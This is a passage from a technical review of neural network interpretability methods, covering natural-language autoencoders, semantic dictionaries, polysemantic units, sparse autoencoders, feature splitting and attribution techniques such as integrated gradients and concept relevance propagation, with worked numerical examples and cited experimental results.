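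An experiment on one publicly released autoencoder supports this objection. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (Denamganaï, 2026) used the reconstructor to test which text best matched an activation. The correct text matched better than texts about other conversations in all 320 comparisons. When the alternative was the same text with one false claim about the conversation, the correct text matched better only 60.2% of the time. Guessing would give 50%, and with only 35 cases and a standard error of 6.7 percentage points, the difference could easily be due to chance. The texts treated as correct also came from the verbalizer, which often invents details, so some of them were probably partly wrong.

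The floppy-ear units, too, may differ in only one detail, and a text can recover most of the variance in an activation while getting that detail wrong. A score of 0.8 therefore does not mean that words preserve 80% of the meaning.

Bazzani and Mossing found that in two of their tests, the texts first became more informative during training and then less so, even as the reconstructions continued to improve. One test was about methods for solving mathematics problems and the other was about when a book was written.

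They also found a conflict between detail and accuracy. For a passage about a Korean-language event at Cornell, the ordinary autoencoder's output wrongly included Berkeley and Loyola. The output of an autoencoder penalised for false claims throughout training was more accurate but lost most of the nuance, describing only an academic event involving Korean language or culture. Penalising false claims only briefly, at the end of training, improved accuracy with much less vagueness.

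Fraser-Taliente and colleagues have some evidence that the texts capture more than a state's identity. In one experiment, Claude Opus 4.6 was about to end a rhyme with "rabbit". The researchers replaced the rabbit-related words in the verbalizer's text with mouse-related ones, reconstructed a vector from each version, and added the difference to the model's activations. The model then switched to a rhyme with "mouse" or "house" about half the time. Šekrst and Geld accept that the edited words pick out a state that affects the output. They reply that the reconstruction score would have been just as high for words that picked out this state but misdescribed its role. The change in the model's behaviour, rather than the score, supports the description.

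Their standard seems right, and it applies to pictures as well. A feature visualization that strongly activates a unit identifies the unit in much the same sense, but a viewer still may not be able to tell which property of the picture matters or what the unit does in the network.

### What examples leave out

The main objection to the 2018 argument is that examples lose information too, because they show individual cases and leave the viewer to work out the rule that connects them. Šekrst and Geld describe a state that is active for Dallas, Houston and El Paso. It might represent Texas, just these three cities, or large cities in the southern United States. Denamganaï similarly points out that a blue circle can't show whether a message means "blue" or "blue circle", and that no single object can illustrate a rule such as "red or blue".

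We can also measure this loss in bits. Suppose a unit is activated by a picture of a ball that is blue, round, shiny, large and in the centre. Suppose also that the unit's rule requires some combination of these five properties, possibly none.

| What the viewer has seen | Rules that still fit | Remaining uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| The ball | 32 | 5 bits |
| Also a small blue, round, shiny ball in a corner, which activates the unit | 8 | 3 bits |
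| Also a red, round, shiny ball, which doesn't activate it | 4 | 2 bits |

The second ball rules out any requirement about size or position, and the red ball shows that colour matters. Even after three well-chosen pictures, the rule could still be "blue", "blue and round", "blue and shiny" or all three properties together. The word "blue" would identify the rule, provided the label was correct. Real images have far more than five properties, and a dictionary that shows one picture per unit gives only the information in the first row.

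Examples and descriptions lose different information. The description "an ear that hangs below the jaw, on any animal" omits the ear's exact shape, but specifies how far it must hang and that the animal can vary. A picture of a drooping ear shows exactly how far that ear droops, but not whether the unit would respond to a shorter one. Similarly, Lad and colleagues generated images for a neuron that responds to eye-like shapes on any background colour, but the images didn't fully convey that the background was irrelevant.

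Putting a rule into words also makes it easier to test. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (2026) describes a feature whose top examples look like step-by-step reasoning. In one, a model plans how to process a text, and in another it works through a problem about sharing toys. From these passages alone, one could reasonably conclude that the feature detects reasoning. The proposed alternative was that the feature responds to certain words common in such passages, including "sharing", "students" and "interface", whatever the context. The two rules predict different results for a sentence that contains one of these words but no reasoning. An ordinary sentence about a new computer's "robust interface" activated the feature strongly, as the second rule predicts.

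## Single units, groups and learned directions

Neither words nor examples can describe a unit well if it responds to several unrelated things, as unit 55 of mixed4e does. Pictures generated to activate it contain the eyes and whiskers of cats, furry legs and the shiny fronts of cars. In *Zoom In*, Olah and colleagues concluded from these pictures that the unit doesn't respond to some subtle property that cats and cars share.

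### How polysemantic units mislead readers

The error depends on how strongly the unit responds to each thing. Suppose cats produce activations of up to 10 and cars of up to 6. The nine photographs with the highest activations will probably all show cats, so the dictionary will show a cat whenever the unit responds to a car. If cars can also produce activations of 10, the nine photographs will be a mixture. A reader may then look for a common property, such as two round shiny things side by side, that has nothing to do with the unit.

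Some units respond to a mixture of inputs too varied to sum up. In the small language model that Bricken and colleagues studied, one neuron responds to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text.

A unit's apparent meaning can also depend on the dataset. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) searched four collections of text for the sentences that most activate units in the final layer of BERT, an early language model. For unit 221, the top sentences from a question-and-answer website were questions about the meaning of songs. The top sentences from Wikipedia began with dates, and those from novels described people taking things out of pockets and briefcases. The units they examined showed an average of 2.5 distinct patterns across the four collections.

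Random directions looked as meaningful as single units. Two annotators both found a pattern in 80% of the sets of ten top sentences for single units and in 82% of those for random directions, compared with 14% of the sets of randomly chosen sentences. Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute this to BERT giving similar sentences similar activation vectors, so that the sentences furthest in any direction tend to resemble each other. A coherent set of exemplars is therefore weak evidence that a direction has one consistent meaning, which is a serious problem for semantic dictionaries.

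A common explanation for polysemantic units is *superposition*, the hypothesis that a network represents more properties than it has units by giving each property its own combination of units. Bricken and colleagues show that polysemantic units can also arise without superposition. They imagine a model with a single neuron that is either on or off, and four equally common contexts, each followed by a different token. If the neuron is on in only one context, the model predicts perfectly there and splits its probability evenly among three tokens in the other contexts. Its average loss, a measure of prediction error, is ¾ · ln 3, or about 0.82. If the neuron is on in two contexts, the model always splits its probability evenly between two tokens, and the loss falls to ln 2, or about 0.69, so training favours the neuron with two meanings.

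### Several descriptions for one unit

The simplest remedy is to give a polysemantic unit several examples or descriptions, grouped by meaning. Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *NeuronScope*, automated this for neurons in three language models:

1. A language model reads the passages that most activate a neuron and writes broad descriptions of what they have in common.
2. It splits these descriptions into separate conditions, such as "activates when the '#' symbol appears in comments".
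3. A program groups conditions with similar wording and picks one to represent each group.
4. The language model rewrites each chosen condition up to five times, keeping versions that better predict the neuron's activations.

The method found between 2.2 and 5.5 meanings per neuron on average, depending on the model and layer. The rewriting raised the correlation between predicted and actual activations by about 0.05 to 0.10, bringing it to between 0.39 and 0.66.

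The number of groups is a poor measure of how polysemantic a neuron is. For one neuron in Llama 3.1 8B, the three descriptions are the token "Rolla" (a city in Missouri), towns known for an institution or event, and the names of any towns, which are narrower and broader versions of the same idea. The method can also lose a meaning. An early description of another neuron was about words like "Calculate" and "Compute", but all six final descriptions are about computer code. Both problems may come from grouping the descriptions instead of the passages. The method can miss meanings that appear only at lower activations, because the passages all come from the top of the activation range.

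Even with a perfect list of a unit's meanings, a reader would have to check the input to know which one applies, because an activation of 5 looks the same whether it comes from a cat or a car. Connections between units are even harder to interpret. Olah and colleagues point out that if a unit with five meanings connects to another with five, there are 25 possible connections between meanings, but the network has only one set of weights for all of them.

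### Groups of channels for one photograph

Instead of adding examples to each unit, one can change the directions that receive entries. *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* does this by combining channels that tend to be active together in a photograph. It first flattens the box of activations into a table A. For mixed4d, A has 196 rows, one for each position, and 528 columns, one for each channel. *Non-negative matrix factorisation* then approximates A as the product of two smaller tables:

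A ≈ WH

If the researcher asks for k groups, W has 196 rows and k columns, and H has k rows and 528 columns. Each row of H gives the weight of every channel in one group, so it is a direction in activation space, and a program can optimise a picture for it. The corresponding column of W gives the strength of that group at every position, which the display can show as a heatmap over the photograph.

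Here is an invented example with three positions, four channels and two groups. The ear group has channel weights (2, 1, 0, 0), and the grass group has (0, 0, 1, 3).

| Position | Strength of ear group | Strength of grass group | Activations of the four channels |
|---|---|---|---|
| On the ear | 3 | 0 | 6, 3, 0, 0 |
| On the grass | 0 | 2 | 0, 0, 2, 6 |
| Where they meet | 1 | 1 | 2, 1, 1, 3 |

The program receives only the last column and searches for the weights and strengths that reproduce it with the smallest squared error. For a real photograph, the match is only approximate. With six groups, W and H together contain 4,344 numbers, compared with 103,488 in A.

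None of the numbers in W and H may be negative. *Deep Feature Factorization For Concept Discovery* (Collins, Achanta and Süsstrunk, 2018), which swaps the letters W and H, explains that this makes each group easier to interpret by itself. Older methods such as principal component analysis allow negative values, so one group can cancel part of another. The 2018 article on semantic dictionaries reports that non-negative groups describe the activations less efficiently but seem more independent and meaningful.

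The drawback is that each photograph needs its own groups. The factorisation minimises the error for one table A, so the best groups for a dog on grass may not suit a bowl of fruit. Channels that respond to fruit may be close to zero throughout the dog photograph, so H would contain almost no information about them. The groups are useful for explaining one image, but unlike a dictionary, they don't provide a fixed table that can be reused for other images.

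Collins and colleagues partly avoid this by stacking the tables of several photographs and computing one H for all of them. In photographs of a gymnast, a single group covered most of her body. With two groups, her midsection was separated from her limbs. With three, her arms were also separated from her legs, and a fourth group picked out the beam. These groups can be compared across the photographs, but what each one covers depends on how many groups the researcher asks for.

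### Activation atlases

An *activation atlas* shows combinations of units that occur across a whole dataset. *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases* compares units to letters. The 26 letters are enough to write any English word, but someone who wants to know what English can express will learn more from common words. To make an atlas of a GoogLeNet layer, a program follows four steps:

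1. It runs one million photographs through the network and keeps the activation vector at one random position in each.
2. It places the vectors on a flat map, with similar vectors close together.
3. It lays a grid over the map and averages the vectors in each square.
4. It optimises a picture for each average.

In the last step, the program doesn't simply maximise the weighted sum h · v, where v is the average vector and h is the activation vector that the picture produces. That would reward a picture for activating a few of the right channels very strongly, even if the overall combination was wrong. It instead maximises

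(h · v)ⁿ⁺¹ / (‖h‖ ‖v‖)ⁿ

which is the weighted sum multiplied by the nth power of the cosine of the angle between h and v. The higher n is, the more the direction of h matters.

The atlas of mixed4c shows animal heads in one corner, which give way to fur, then to legs on different kinds of ground, and then to sand and water. This gives a much better overview of the layer than 512 pictures of single units. However, an average can also represent more than one thing. One picture in an atlas for "great white shark" resembles both a shark's teeth and the red stitching on a baseball. The researchers guessed that adding a baseball to a photograph might therefore make the network classify it as a shark, and pasting one into a photograph of a grey whale did change the top class to "great white shark". Ten such patches, each tested on 1,000 photographs, produced the intended class in about two out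 of five cases. The researchers chose these examples by hand, so the result doesn't show how common such double meanings are.

An atlas can't replace a dictionary, because it doesn't break an activation vector into parts. If a position contains both an ear and some grass, the atlas has one picture for the combination, provided similar combinations are common enough in the sample. Its contents also depend on the grid's size, because a square that is too large can average away an important distinction.

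### Sparse autoencoders

Sparse autoencoders learn one set of directions for all inputs, so each direction can have a permanent entry. Bricken and colleagues write an activation vector x as

x ≈ b + f₁(x)d₁ + f₂(x)d₂ + … + fₘ(x)dₘ

Here b is a constant vector, each dᵢ is a learned direction of length 1, and fᵢ(x) is the non-negative activation of feature i on input x. Training minimises the squared error of the approximation plus a penalty proportional to the sum of the feature activations. The penalty keeps most features at zero on each input, so the approximation uses only a few directions.

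There can be more features than units. For a layer of 512 neurons, Bricken and colleagues trained autoencoders with between 512 and 131,072 features. An invented layer with only two units shows how this can work. Suppose the autoencoder has learned three directions:

| Feature | Direction |
|---|---|
| Cat | (1, 0) |
| Car | (0, 1) |
| Bird | (0.6, 0.8) |

Both units are polysemantic, since one responds to cats and birds and the other to cars and birds. But if a photograph produces the vector (3, 4), the autoencoder can represent it as a bird with an activation of 5. It could also represent it as a cat with an activation of 3 and a car with an activation of 4, but these add up to 7, so the penalty favours the bird. This is wrong if the photograph does contain a cat and a car, so the method relies on such photographs being rare.

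A program makes a dictionary entry for a feature by collecting inputs with various values of fᵢ(x). These entries can reveal things that don't appear in entries for single neurons. Bricken and colleagues looked for Arabic script among the top 20 examples of every neuron in their model and found only one passage, in the examples for one neuron. The autoencoder has a feature that responds mainly to Arabic script, and its direction has weights of magnitude at least 0.1 on 27 neurons.

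The decomposition is incomplete. When Bricken and colleagues replaced the layer's activations with an approximation from 4,096 features, they preserved 79% of the layer's contribution to the model's predictions. With 131,072 features, they preserved 94.5%. By this measure, a reader who understood every feature in the smaller set would still be missing about a fifth of what the layer does.

### Learned directions compared with single neurons

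Bricken and colleagues also had one team member rate how interpretable neurons and features were without knowing which was which, using examples from the whole activation range. The median score was 0 for neurons and 12 for features, where scores above 8 meant quite interpretable. The difference is large, but it comes from one rater and a one-layer model.

In *Choosing the right basis for interpretability*, Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2024) made the comparison on image classifiers, with many more people. They recruited 481 people for three experiments and analysed the answers of 392. Each person took the two-image choice test on 40 units, either all neurons or all learned directions.

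For each of 80 neurons per network, the researchers took the 300 photographs that activated it most and used non-negative matrix factorisation to find ten directions in the layer's activations. They matched the neuron with the direction that was most often the strongest in those photographs. Each matching direction affected the network's output at least as much as its neuron did.

In the first experiment, participants could often choose correctly by elimination. The researchers made this harder in the other two experiments by choosing weakly activating images from categories similar to those of the strongly activating images.

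| Network | Weakly activating images | Learned directions | Neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | Any category | 83.5% | 78.8% |
| ResNet-50 | Similar categories | 85.1% | 76.2% |
| VGG16 | Similar categories | 81.5% | 77.1% |

People did significantly better with learned directions than with neurons in all three experiments. The largest gap was nine percentage points. If people either knew the answer or guessed, this means they knew it in about 70% of trials with learned directions and 52% with neurons. Learned directions were also easier to interpret in deeper layers, whereas neurons showed no significant trend.

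ResNet-50 was significantly easier to interpret than VGG16 when comparing learned directions, but the two were about equal when comparing individual neurons. ResNet-50's learned directions were also spread over more neurons, which suggests that looking at neurons one at a time misses more of what ResNet-50 represents than of what VGG16 does.

These experiments probably show learned directions at their best. Colin and colleagues tested only the dominant direction for each neuron and left out the other nine, which may be less clear. They did not test a complete dictionary for a layer or directions from a sparse autoencoder. The photographs also came from the ends of the activation range, and they found that some trials could still be solved from categories alone.

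Recent work on language models has made the case against neurons less clear. Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, compared neurons with the features of transcoders, which are related to sparse autoencoders but imitate a layer's computation. They measured how easily a unit's examples could be distinguished from others, and treated a neuron's positive and negative activations as separate units. Neurons did about as well as transcoder features when the examples came from the top of the activation range, but noticeably worse when they came from the whole range. This fits the earlier finding that many polysemantic neurons look simple if one sees only their top examples.

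Many learned features were also close copies of neurons. In the later layers of 13 published transcoders, such features accounted for around half of all feature activations. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that about 100 neurons were enough to control a model's behaviour on a grammar task. Neurons therefore seem a reasonable basis for some purposes.

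Neurons are much worse for very specific things. Shabalin and Piotrowski took 1,500 two-word phrases and looked for the transcoder feature that best detected each one. In 75.6% of cases, the feature's top example showed it responding to the phrase. This almost never happened for neurons, even though their activations could be used to detect the phrases very accurately. A dictionary of neurons would therefore have no readable entry for most of these phrases.

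### Feature splitting

Learned dictionaries have no natural size, and a larger one often has several similar features where a smaller one has a single feature, which is called *feature splitting*. For Bricken and colleagues' model, the smallest dictionary has 512 features, one of them for base64, a way of writing computer data as letters, digits and a few symbols. The dictionary with 4,096 features has three for base64, and the one with 16,384 has many more.

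When the dictionary has room for another feature, training favours splitting a feature in two because this reduces the error while barely raising the penalty on total activation. Suppose letters in base64 produce the activation vector (4, 3) and digits produce (5, 0). A single feature pointing halfway between them can approximate either vector with a squared error of 2.5. With one feature for letters and another for digits, the error falls to zero. Only one of the two is active at a time, so the total activation rises only from about 4.7 to 5.

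Some splits reveal real distinctions. Of the three base64 features, one responds mostly to letters and another to digits. This distinction helps the model predict the next token, because two neighbouring digits normally form one token, so a single-digit token is unlikely to be followed by another digit. The third feature puzzled the researchers until they decoded its top examples and found that they encoded ordinary text. The examples were accurate, but a reader who saw only the encoded strings would have had little chance of working out what distinguished them.

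Other splits remove a feature that a reader would want. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) gives the example of a punctuation feature that splits into separate features for commas, full stops and question marks. If the model treats all punctuation alike, the general feature may have been more useful, but the larger dictionary no longer contains it.

*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) defines a related problem, *absorption*, in which the general feature survives but is inactive in some cases where it should be active. Bricken and colleagues' Arabic feature showed a gap of this kind in a sample of passages, where it was inactive on the prefix "al-" (Arabic for "the") and another Arabic feature was active instead. An entry made only of activating examples can't show such a gap, because it leaves out the cases where the feature is inactive.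 Making the dictionary smaller doesn't fully solve the problem, because small dictionaries tend to merge things that often occur together, an error known as *hedging*.

Bricken and colleagues suspected that there is an ideal set of features, which small dictionaries summarise and larger ones approach. If so, the choice of size matters less, because a small dictionary is a rougher version of a large one. Later evidence makes this doubtful. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (2025) compares dictionaries of different sizes and finds that the larger ones contain both new features and features similar to those in smaller ones. It concludes that making dictionaries larger is unlikely to produce a set of features that suits every purpose, and that the choice of size is subjective. *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (2026) argues that the training method splits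 hierarchies whether or not the network represents them. A split is therefore weak evidence about how the network organises its concepts.

The features in larger dictionaries may also depend more on chance. Shabalin and Piotrowski retrained a series of transcoders from a different random start and checked which features had a close match in the new run. In a dictionary of 32,000 features, about 9,800 did, and most of these were copies of neurons. In a dictionary of a million features, only about 22,000 did, though these were more active than most and made up 14% of all feature activations.

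After splitting, the top examples of two closely related features may look almost identical, as with GoogLeNet's floppy-ear units but on a much larger scale. Showing each feature's examples separately is therefore not enough for readers to distinguish them. A more useful entry would include inputs that activate one feature but leave its closest neighbours inactive.

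## Attribution to and from a hidden layer

A very active unit may have little effect on the network's output, so a semantic dictionary works best with attribution. Attribution lets a reader rank the entries of a hidden layer by their contribution to an output such as "Labrador retriever", and see which entries in one layer led to an entry in a later layer.

### Activation times gradient

*The Building Blocks of Interpretability* estimates attribution by treating the rest of the network as if it were linear. It multiplies a unit's activation by the gradient, which is the rate at which the target changes with that activation. The target can be a class score or another unit's activation.

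The same product approximates how much a score y would fall if someone set the unit's activation aₖ to zero:

y − y(with aₖ = 0) ≈ aₖ · ∂y/∂aₖ

*Pruning for Feature-Preserving Circuits in CNNs* (2022) gives this derivation for a network's loss instead of a class score. Researchers use such estimates to find units they can delete to make a network smaller. *Importance Estimation for Neural Network Pruning* (2019) reports that a version of the estimate agreed well with the true effect of removing a unit.

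Here is an invented example with four channels, each active at only one position in the photograph.

| Channel | Activation | Gradient of the "Labrador" score | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grass | 5 | 0.05 | 0.25 |
| Floppy ear | 3 | 0.4 | 1.2 |
| Snout | 2 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| Pointed ear | 1 | −0.6 | −0.6 |

Grass has the highest activation, but the floppy ear comes first when the dictionary is sorted by contribution, with almost five times the contribution of grass. The pointed ear contributes negatively to "Labrador", which you can't tell from its activation alone.

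Something similar seems to happen in real networks. *From What to How* (Dreyer, Hufe and colleagues, 2025) studied sparse autoencoder features in CLIP, a model that matches images with texts. Its results for two versions of CLIP suggest that some highly active features contribute nothing to the match or even weaken it.

In a convolutional layer, each channel k has an activation aₚₖ at every position p. A channel's contribution is the sum over all positions:

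C(k) = Σₚ aₚₖ · ∂y/∂aₚₖ

A position's contribution is the sum over all channels:

S(p) = Σₖ aₚₖ · ∂y/∂aₚₖ

For mixed4d in GoogLeNet, the first formula gives 528 numbers for each class and the second gives 196.

To measure the effect of one hidden layer on another, one replaces the class score with an activation in the later layer. If b(q, j) is the activation of channel j at position q there, the contribution of channel k to channel j is

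C(k → j) = Σ_q Σₚ aₚₖ · ∂b(q, j)/∂aₚₖ

The estimate also works for a dictionary of learned directions, not only for a dictionary of single units. If a feature has activation f and direction d, its estimated contribution is f times the weighted sum d · ∇y, where ∇y is the list of gradients for all the units.

### The 2018 interfaces

Researchers usually display attribution as a saliency map, a heatmap of the pixels that most affected one class score. According to the 2018 article, a pixel has little meaning apart from its neighbours, and a map for one class gives the reader no way to examine a point more closely. The article's interactive displays therefore apply attribution to hidden layers.

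One display is organised by position. It calculates how much each position in several hidden layers contributed to each of the 1,000 classes, and condenses these numbers into an overlay on a grid of feature visualizations. When the reader points at a position, a legend lists the classes that position supports most. The display also highlights the parts of the other hidden layers most closely connected to the selected position.

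These maps use an approximation of GoogLeNet's gradients. At several points the network keeps only the largest activation in each small neighbourhood, so the exact gradient goes only to that position, which would make the maps noisy. The researchers instead share the gradient in proportion to activation, so three positions with activations of 6, 3 and 1 would receive 60%, 30% and 10% of it. They also cancel out checkerboard patterns. These changes make the maps easier to read, but the maps then describe a slightly different calculation from the one the network performs.

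Another display shows the pictures of the channels that contributed most to the output. Pointing at a channel brings up a heatmap of its activation over the photograph and a list of the classes it supports. Clicking on it shows which channels in lower layers contributed most to it and which channels in higher layers it supports most. A reader could start from a floppy-ear channel, look in lower layers for the fur and edge detectors that contribute to it, then look in higher layers for a dog-head detector that it helps to activate.

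The article's opening figure compares two possible classes for the same photograph, using the channels of mixed4d. The invented example can be extended to show how this works:

| Channel | Contribution to "Labrador" | Contribution to "tiger cat" | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Floppy ear | 1.2 | −0.3 | 1.5 |
| Snout | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Grass | 0.25 | 0.2 | 0.05 |
| Pointed ear | −0.6 | 0.7 | −1.3 |

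Grass supports both classes about equally, so it barely affects the choice between them. The floppy ear is the main reason for choosing "Labrador", and the pointed ear is the main reason against it.

The arithmetic works without the dictionary's pictures, but the pictures let the reader judge whether the network's reasons are good. If grass had the largest difference, for example, one would suspect that the network had learned where dogs tend to be photographed.

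### What the sums hide

Adding up contributions over positions can make an important channel look irrelevant. Suppose the floppy-ear channel contributes 1.2 at the dog's ear and −1.2 at a leather bag in the background. Its total is zero, the same as for a channel that is inactive everywhere. The heatmap in the channel display wouldn't reveal this, because it shows where the channel is active, not whether it raises or lowers the score there.

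Bertolini, Clevert and Montanari (2022), in *Explaining, Evaluating and Enhancing Neural Networks' Learned Representations*, discuss this kind of cancellation for attribution between any two convolutional layers. They compare three ways to combine a set of contributions:

| Contributions | Mean | Mean of absolute values | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| −1, 1, 0, 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.67 |
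| 1, 1, 1, 0 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.25 |

The mean can't distinguish the first two rows. Taking absolute values separates them but discards the sign of each contribution. The variance is low when nearly all the contributions are large and equal, so it can understate the importance of a channel that helps everywhere.

Summing over channels hides how much each one contributed. A position on the dog's head may contribute 1.8 to "Labrador", but the total doesn't show whether this came from the ear, the snout or both.

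The 2018 article calls both kinds of sum "extremely lossy", but keeping every number isn't practical. For one class, mixed4d has 103,488 separate contributions. Between mixed4c and mixed4d there are about 270,000 pairs of channels and over ten billion pairs of individual activations, although many of the activation pairs have no connection. As a compromise, the article uses matrix factorisation to combine channels into groups. To explain what caused an output, it suggests factorising the contributions instead of the activations.

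### Path dependence

Activation times gradient is exact if the target is a weighted sum of the activations. Otherwise it can go wrong, because it relies on the gradient at a single point. Consider a unit that adds two inputs, subtracts 1 and replaces negative results with zero:

f(a, b) = max(0, a + b − 1)

At a = b = 1, the output is 1. Both gradients are also 1, so each input receives a credit of 1 × 1 = 1. The credits add up to 2, twice the output.

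Each credit correctly predicts the effect of removing that input alone, because f(0, 1) and f(1, 0) are both zero. The problem comes from treating the credits as shares of the output. Counting the −1 as a third contribution would make the total correct, but we would still have to decide how to divide the output between a and b.

One way to obtain shares is to start with both inputs at zero, raise them to 1 and credit each input with the increase in output that it causes. The result depends on the path:

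| Method | Credit for a | Credit for b | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activation times gradient | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Raise a first, then b | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Raise b first, then a | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Raise both together | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |

The last row is an example of *integrated gradients*, which scales all the activations up together from zero and averages the gradient along the way:

credit for aᵢ = aᵢ · ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂aᵢ (s·a) ds

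Here s rises from 0 to 1. In the example, both gradients are 0 for the first half of the path and 1 for the second half, so the average is 0.5.

Apollo Research's *Interpretability*, a post defending integrated gradients, argues that the straight path is the right choice for hidden layers because it is the only one that gives consistent credits when one replaces a layer's axes with another set of perpendicular axes. This consistency is useful for dictionaries whose entries aren't single units. The post leaves open where the path should start, which could be zero or the average activation over a dataset. A commenter objected that credits don't need to add up to the output, and saw no reason to care about the gradient at the starting point.

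The opposite error occurs when inputs are redundant. With g(a, b) = min(1, a + b), the output at a = b = 1 is again 1, but both gradients are zero, so neither input receives credit. Removing one input would change nothing, but removing both would reduce the output to zero. This could happen in a semantic dictionary, because GoogLeNet has several floppy-ear channels. If any one of them were enough to identify the ear, each could have a contribution near zero, and a reader would wrongly conclude that the ears didn't matter.

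### How well the linear estimate holds up

Olah and colleagues acknowledge path dependence in the 2018 article but give two reasons to think it isn't a dominant concern. The relationship between adjacent layers is essentially linear, and for layers further apart, in their experience, attribution from high-level features to the output is much more consistent than attribution from pixels.

The claim about adjacent layers is too strong. The function f above is a weighted sum followed by the rectified linear function, which is how a unit in GoogLeNet depends on the layer before it. The estimate is exact for changes that keep the unit active, but it can fail when removing an input would switch the unit off. Attributing to the weighted sum before rectification would avoid this problem. Also, mixed4c and mixed4d are blocks rather than single layers, and some of the connections between them pass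 through two layers of weights.

Kim, Han and Kwak (2026), in *From Local to Global to Mechanistic*, tested attribution between hidden layers of ResNet-50. They found directions in each layer by grouping similar activation vectors. For a given direction in a later layer, they ranked the directions in an earlier layer by estimated contribution, then removed them in that order and measured how quickly the later layer stopped resembling its target. The better the ranking, the faster this resemblance should drop. Over 100 photographs, integrated gradients did better than the other methods, including activation times gradient.

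This suggests that the choice of path matters between hidden layers, at least when they are several layers apart. But Kim and colleagues measured resemblance by the angle between vectors, which adds a non-linearity that ordinary attribution to a unit doesn't have. Some of the advantage of integrated gradients may come from that non-linearity.

The evidence from layers near the output is more favourable to the 2018 method. Dreyer and colleagues used activation times gradient to estimate the contributions of features from the last block of CLIP's image network. They set the features with the largest contributions to zero and measured how much the match between image and text weakened. They also started with every feature at zero and restored the most important ones first. The simple estimate performed about as well as integrated gradients with ten steps, which takes roughly ten times as much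 computation. However, very little computation remains after this block, so little can make a linear estimate inaccurate.

It can fail badly over longer distances. In *RelP*, Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues (2025) replaced activations in language models with those from a slightly different prompt and compared the actual effects with estimates. They calculated each estimate by multiplying the change in activation by the gradient. When the replacement is zero, this gives the 2018 formula with the opposite sign. For one type of layer in GPT-2 Large, the correlation between estimated and actual effects was 0.006. It rose to 0.956 when they changed how they propagated the gradients.

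The accuracy of attribution can also differ between models of the same kind. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) compares estimated and actual effects in two models that control robots. The correlation was 0.946 for GR00T N1.7. For π0.5, the estimate had the wrong sign for one kind of change to the input. For other kinds, it underestimated the effects, and more so in later layers, which doesn't fit the expectation that attribution becomes more reliable closer to the output.

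A reader who has found the five channels with the largest contributions can check them by setting each one to zero in turn and rerunning the network, which takes only five extra runs. To detect redundancy, the reader would also have to remove similar channels together.

### Concept relevance propagation

The 2018 article uses attribution to rank dictionary entries, but the pictures depend only on activation. *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation* (Achtibat, Dreyer and colleagues, 2022) also uses attribution to choose the examples. It describes the earlier work as an informal proof of concept, limited by its linear approximation and by choosing examples for high activation.

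Their method, usually shortened to CRP, builds on *layer-wise relevance propagation*, which starts with a class score and passes it back through the network. "Relevance" is its name for a unit's contribution. CRP has four steps:

1. The program sets the relevance of the chosen class to its score and that of every other class to zero.
2. Going back one layer at a time, each unit divides its relevance among its inputs in proportion to their part in its weighted sum.
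3. At a chosen hidden layer, the program sets the relevance of every channel except one to zero.
4. It continues back to the pixels, which produces a heatmap for that channel's part in that class. Adding up the heatmap gives the channel's total contribution.

In its basic form, the second step uses the formula

R(i ← j) = (aᵢwᵢⱼ / zⱼ) · Rⱼ

where wᵢⱼ is the weight between input i and unit j, zⱼ is the sum of all the products aᵢwᵢⱼ, and Rⱼ is the unit's relevance. If a unit has a relevance of 1.2 and its two inputs add 1.5 and 0.5 to its weighted sum, they receive 0.9 and 0.3. Nothing is lost, so the total relevance stays the same from layer to layer.

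This method is similar to the 2018 method. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues note that for linear layers, the basic rule is equivalent to multiplying each input by its gradient. In practice, researchers use different rules for different layers to reduce noise. They also still have to choose how to share credit. For f(1, 1), the formula gives each input 0.5, but only because it leaves the −1 out of the division.

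Achtibat and colleagues choose examples for a channel by ranking photographs according to the channel's relevance instead of its activation. One channel can then have different examples for different classes. They tried this on a VGG-16 image classifier that had used a watermark to recognise a photograph of a safe. The examples with the highest activation suggested that several of the channels involved respond to white strokes, while those with the highest relevance showed more specifically that the network uses these channels to detect written characters.

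The researchers then looked for other classes that used one of these channels, number 361. It helped the network recognise whistles, mops and can openers, whose photographs often had similar watermarks. But it also responded legitimately to a puma's whiskers and to spiderwebs, so removing it would have made the network worse at recognising some classes. The researchers also switched off the 20 most relevant channels in the area of the watermark, one after another, and found that the watermark had helped the network recognise the safe but wasn't decisive.

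Relevance can also distinguish channels that a reader might take for duplicates from their activations alone. Four channels in another VGG-16 all respond to buttons or keys, and their activations on a given photograph are partly similar. For a photograph of a remote control, the two channels for round buttons count in favour of "remote control", one for keyboard layouts counts against it, and the fourth has no effect. For a laptop, the signs are almost reversed. The fourth channel matters mainly for "typewriter keyboard". The same analysis could show whether GoogLeNet uses its floppy-ear channels differently.

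CRP can also trace a channel to lower layers. In a photograph of a bee-eater, a colourful bird, one channel seemed to respond to animals on branches. The lower-level channels that contributed most to it responded to horizontal pieces of wood, knobbly brown textures and colourful feathers. This is the same kind of search as clicking through the 2018 display.

### Do examples make attribution easier to read?

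Achtibat and colleagues tested their explanations on people recruited online. They trained one classifier to rely on a thick black border around images and another to ignore it. Participants saw explanations of individual predictions and judged whether the border had affected those predictions. Each of five groups of 25 people saw explanations from a different method. The table shows the results for three of the methods.

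| Explanation | Correct when the border mattered | Correct when it didn't |
|---|---|---|
| CRP heatmaps with examples | 89.1% | 72.6% |
| Grad-CAM, a coarse heatmap from a late layer | 74.9% | 52.6% |
| Integrated gradients for pixels | 53.7% | 49.7% |

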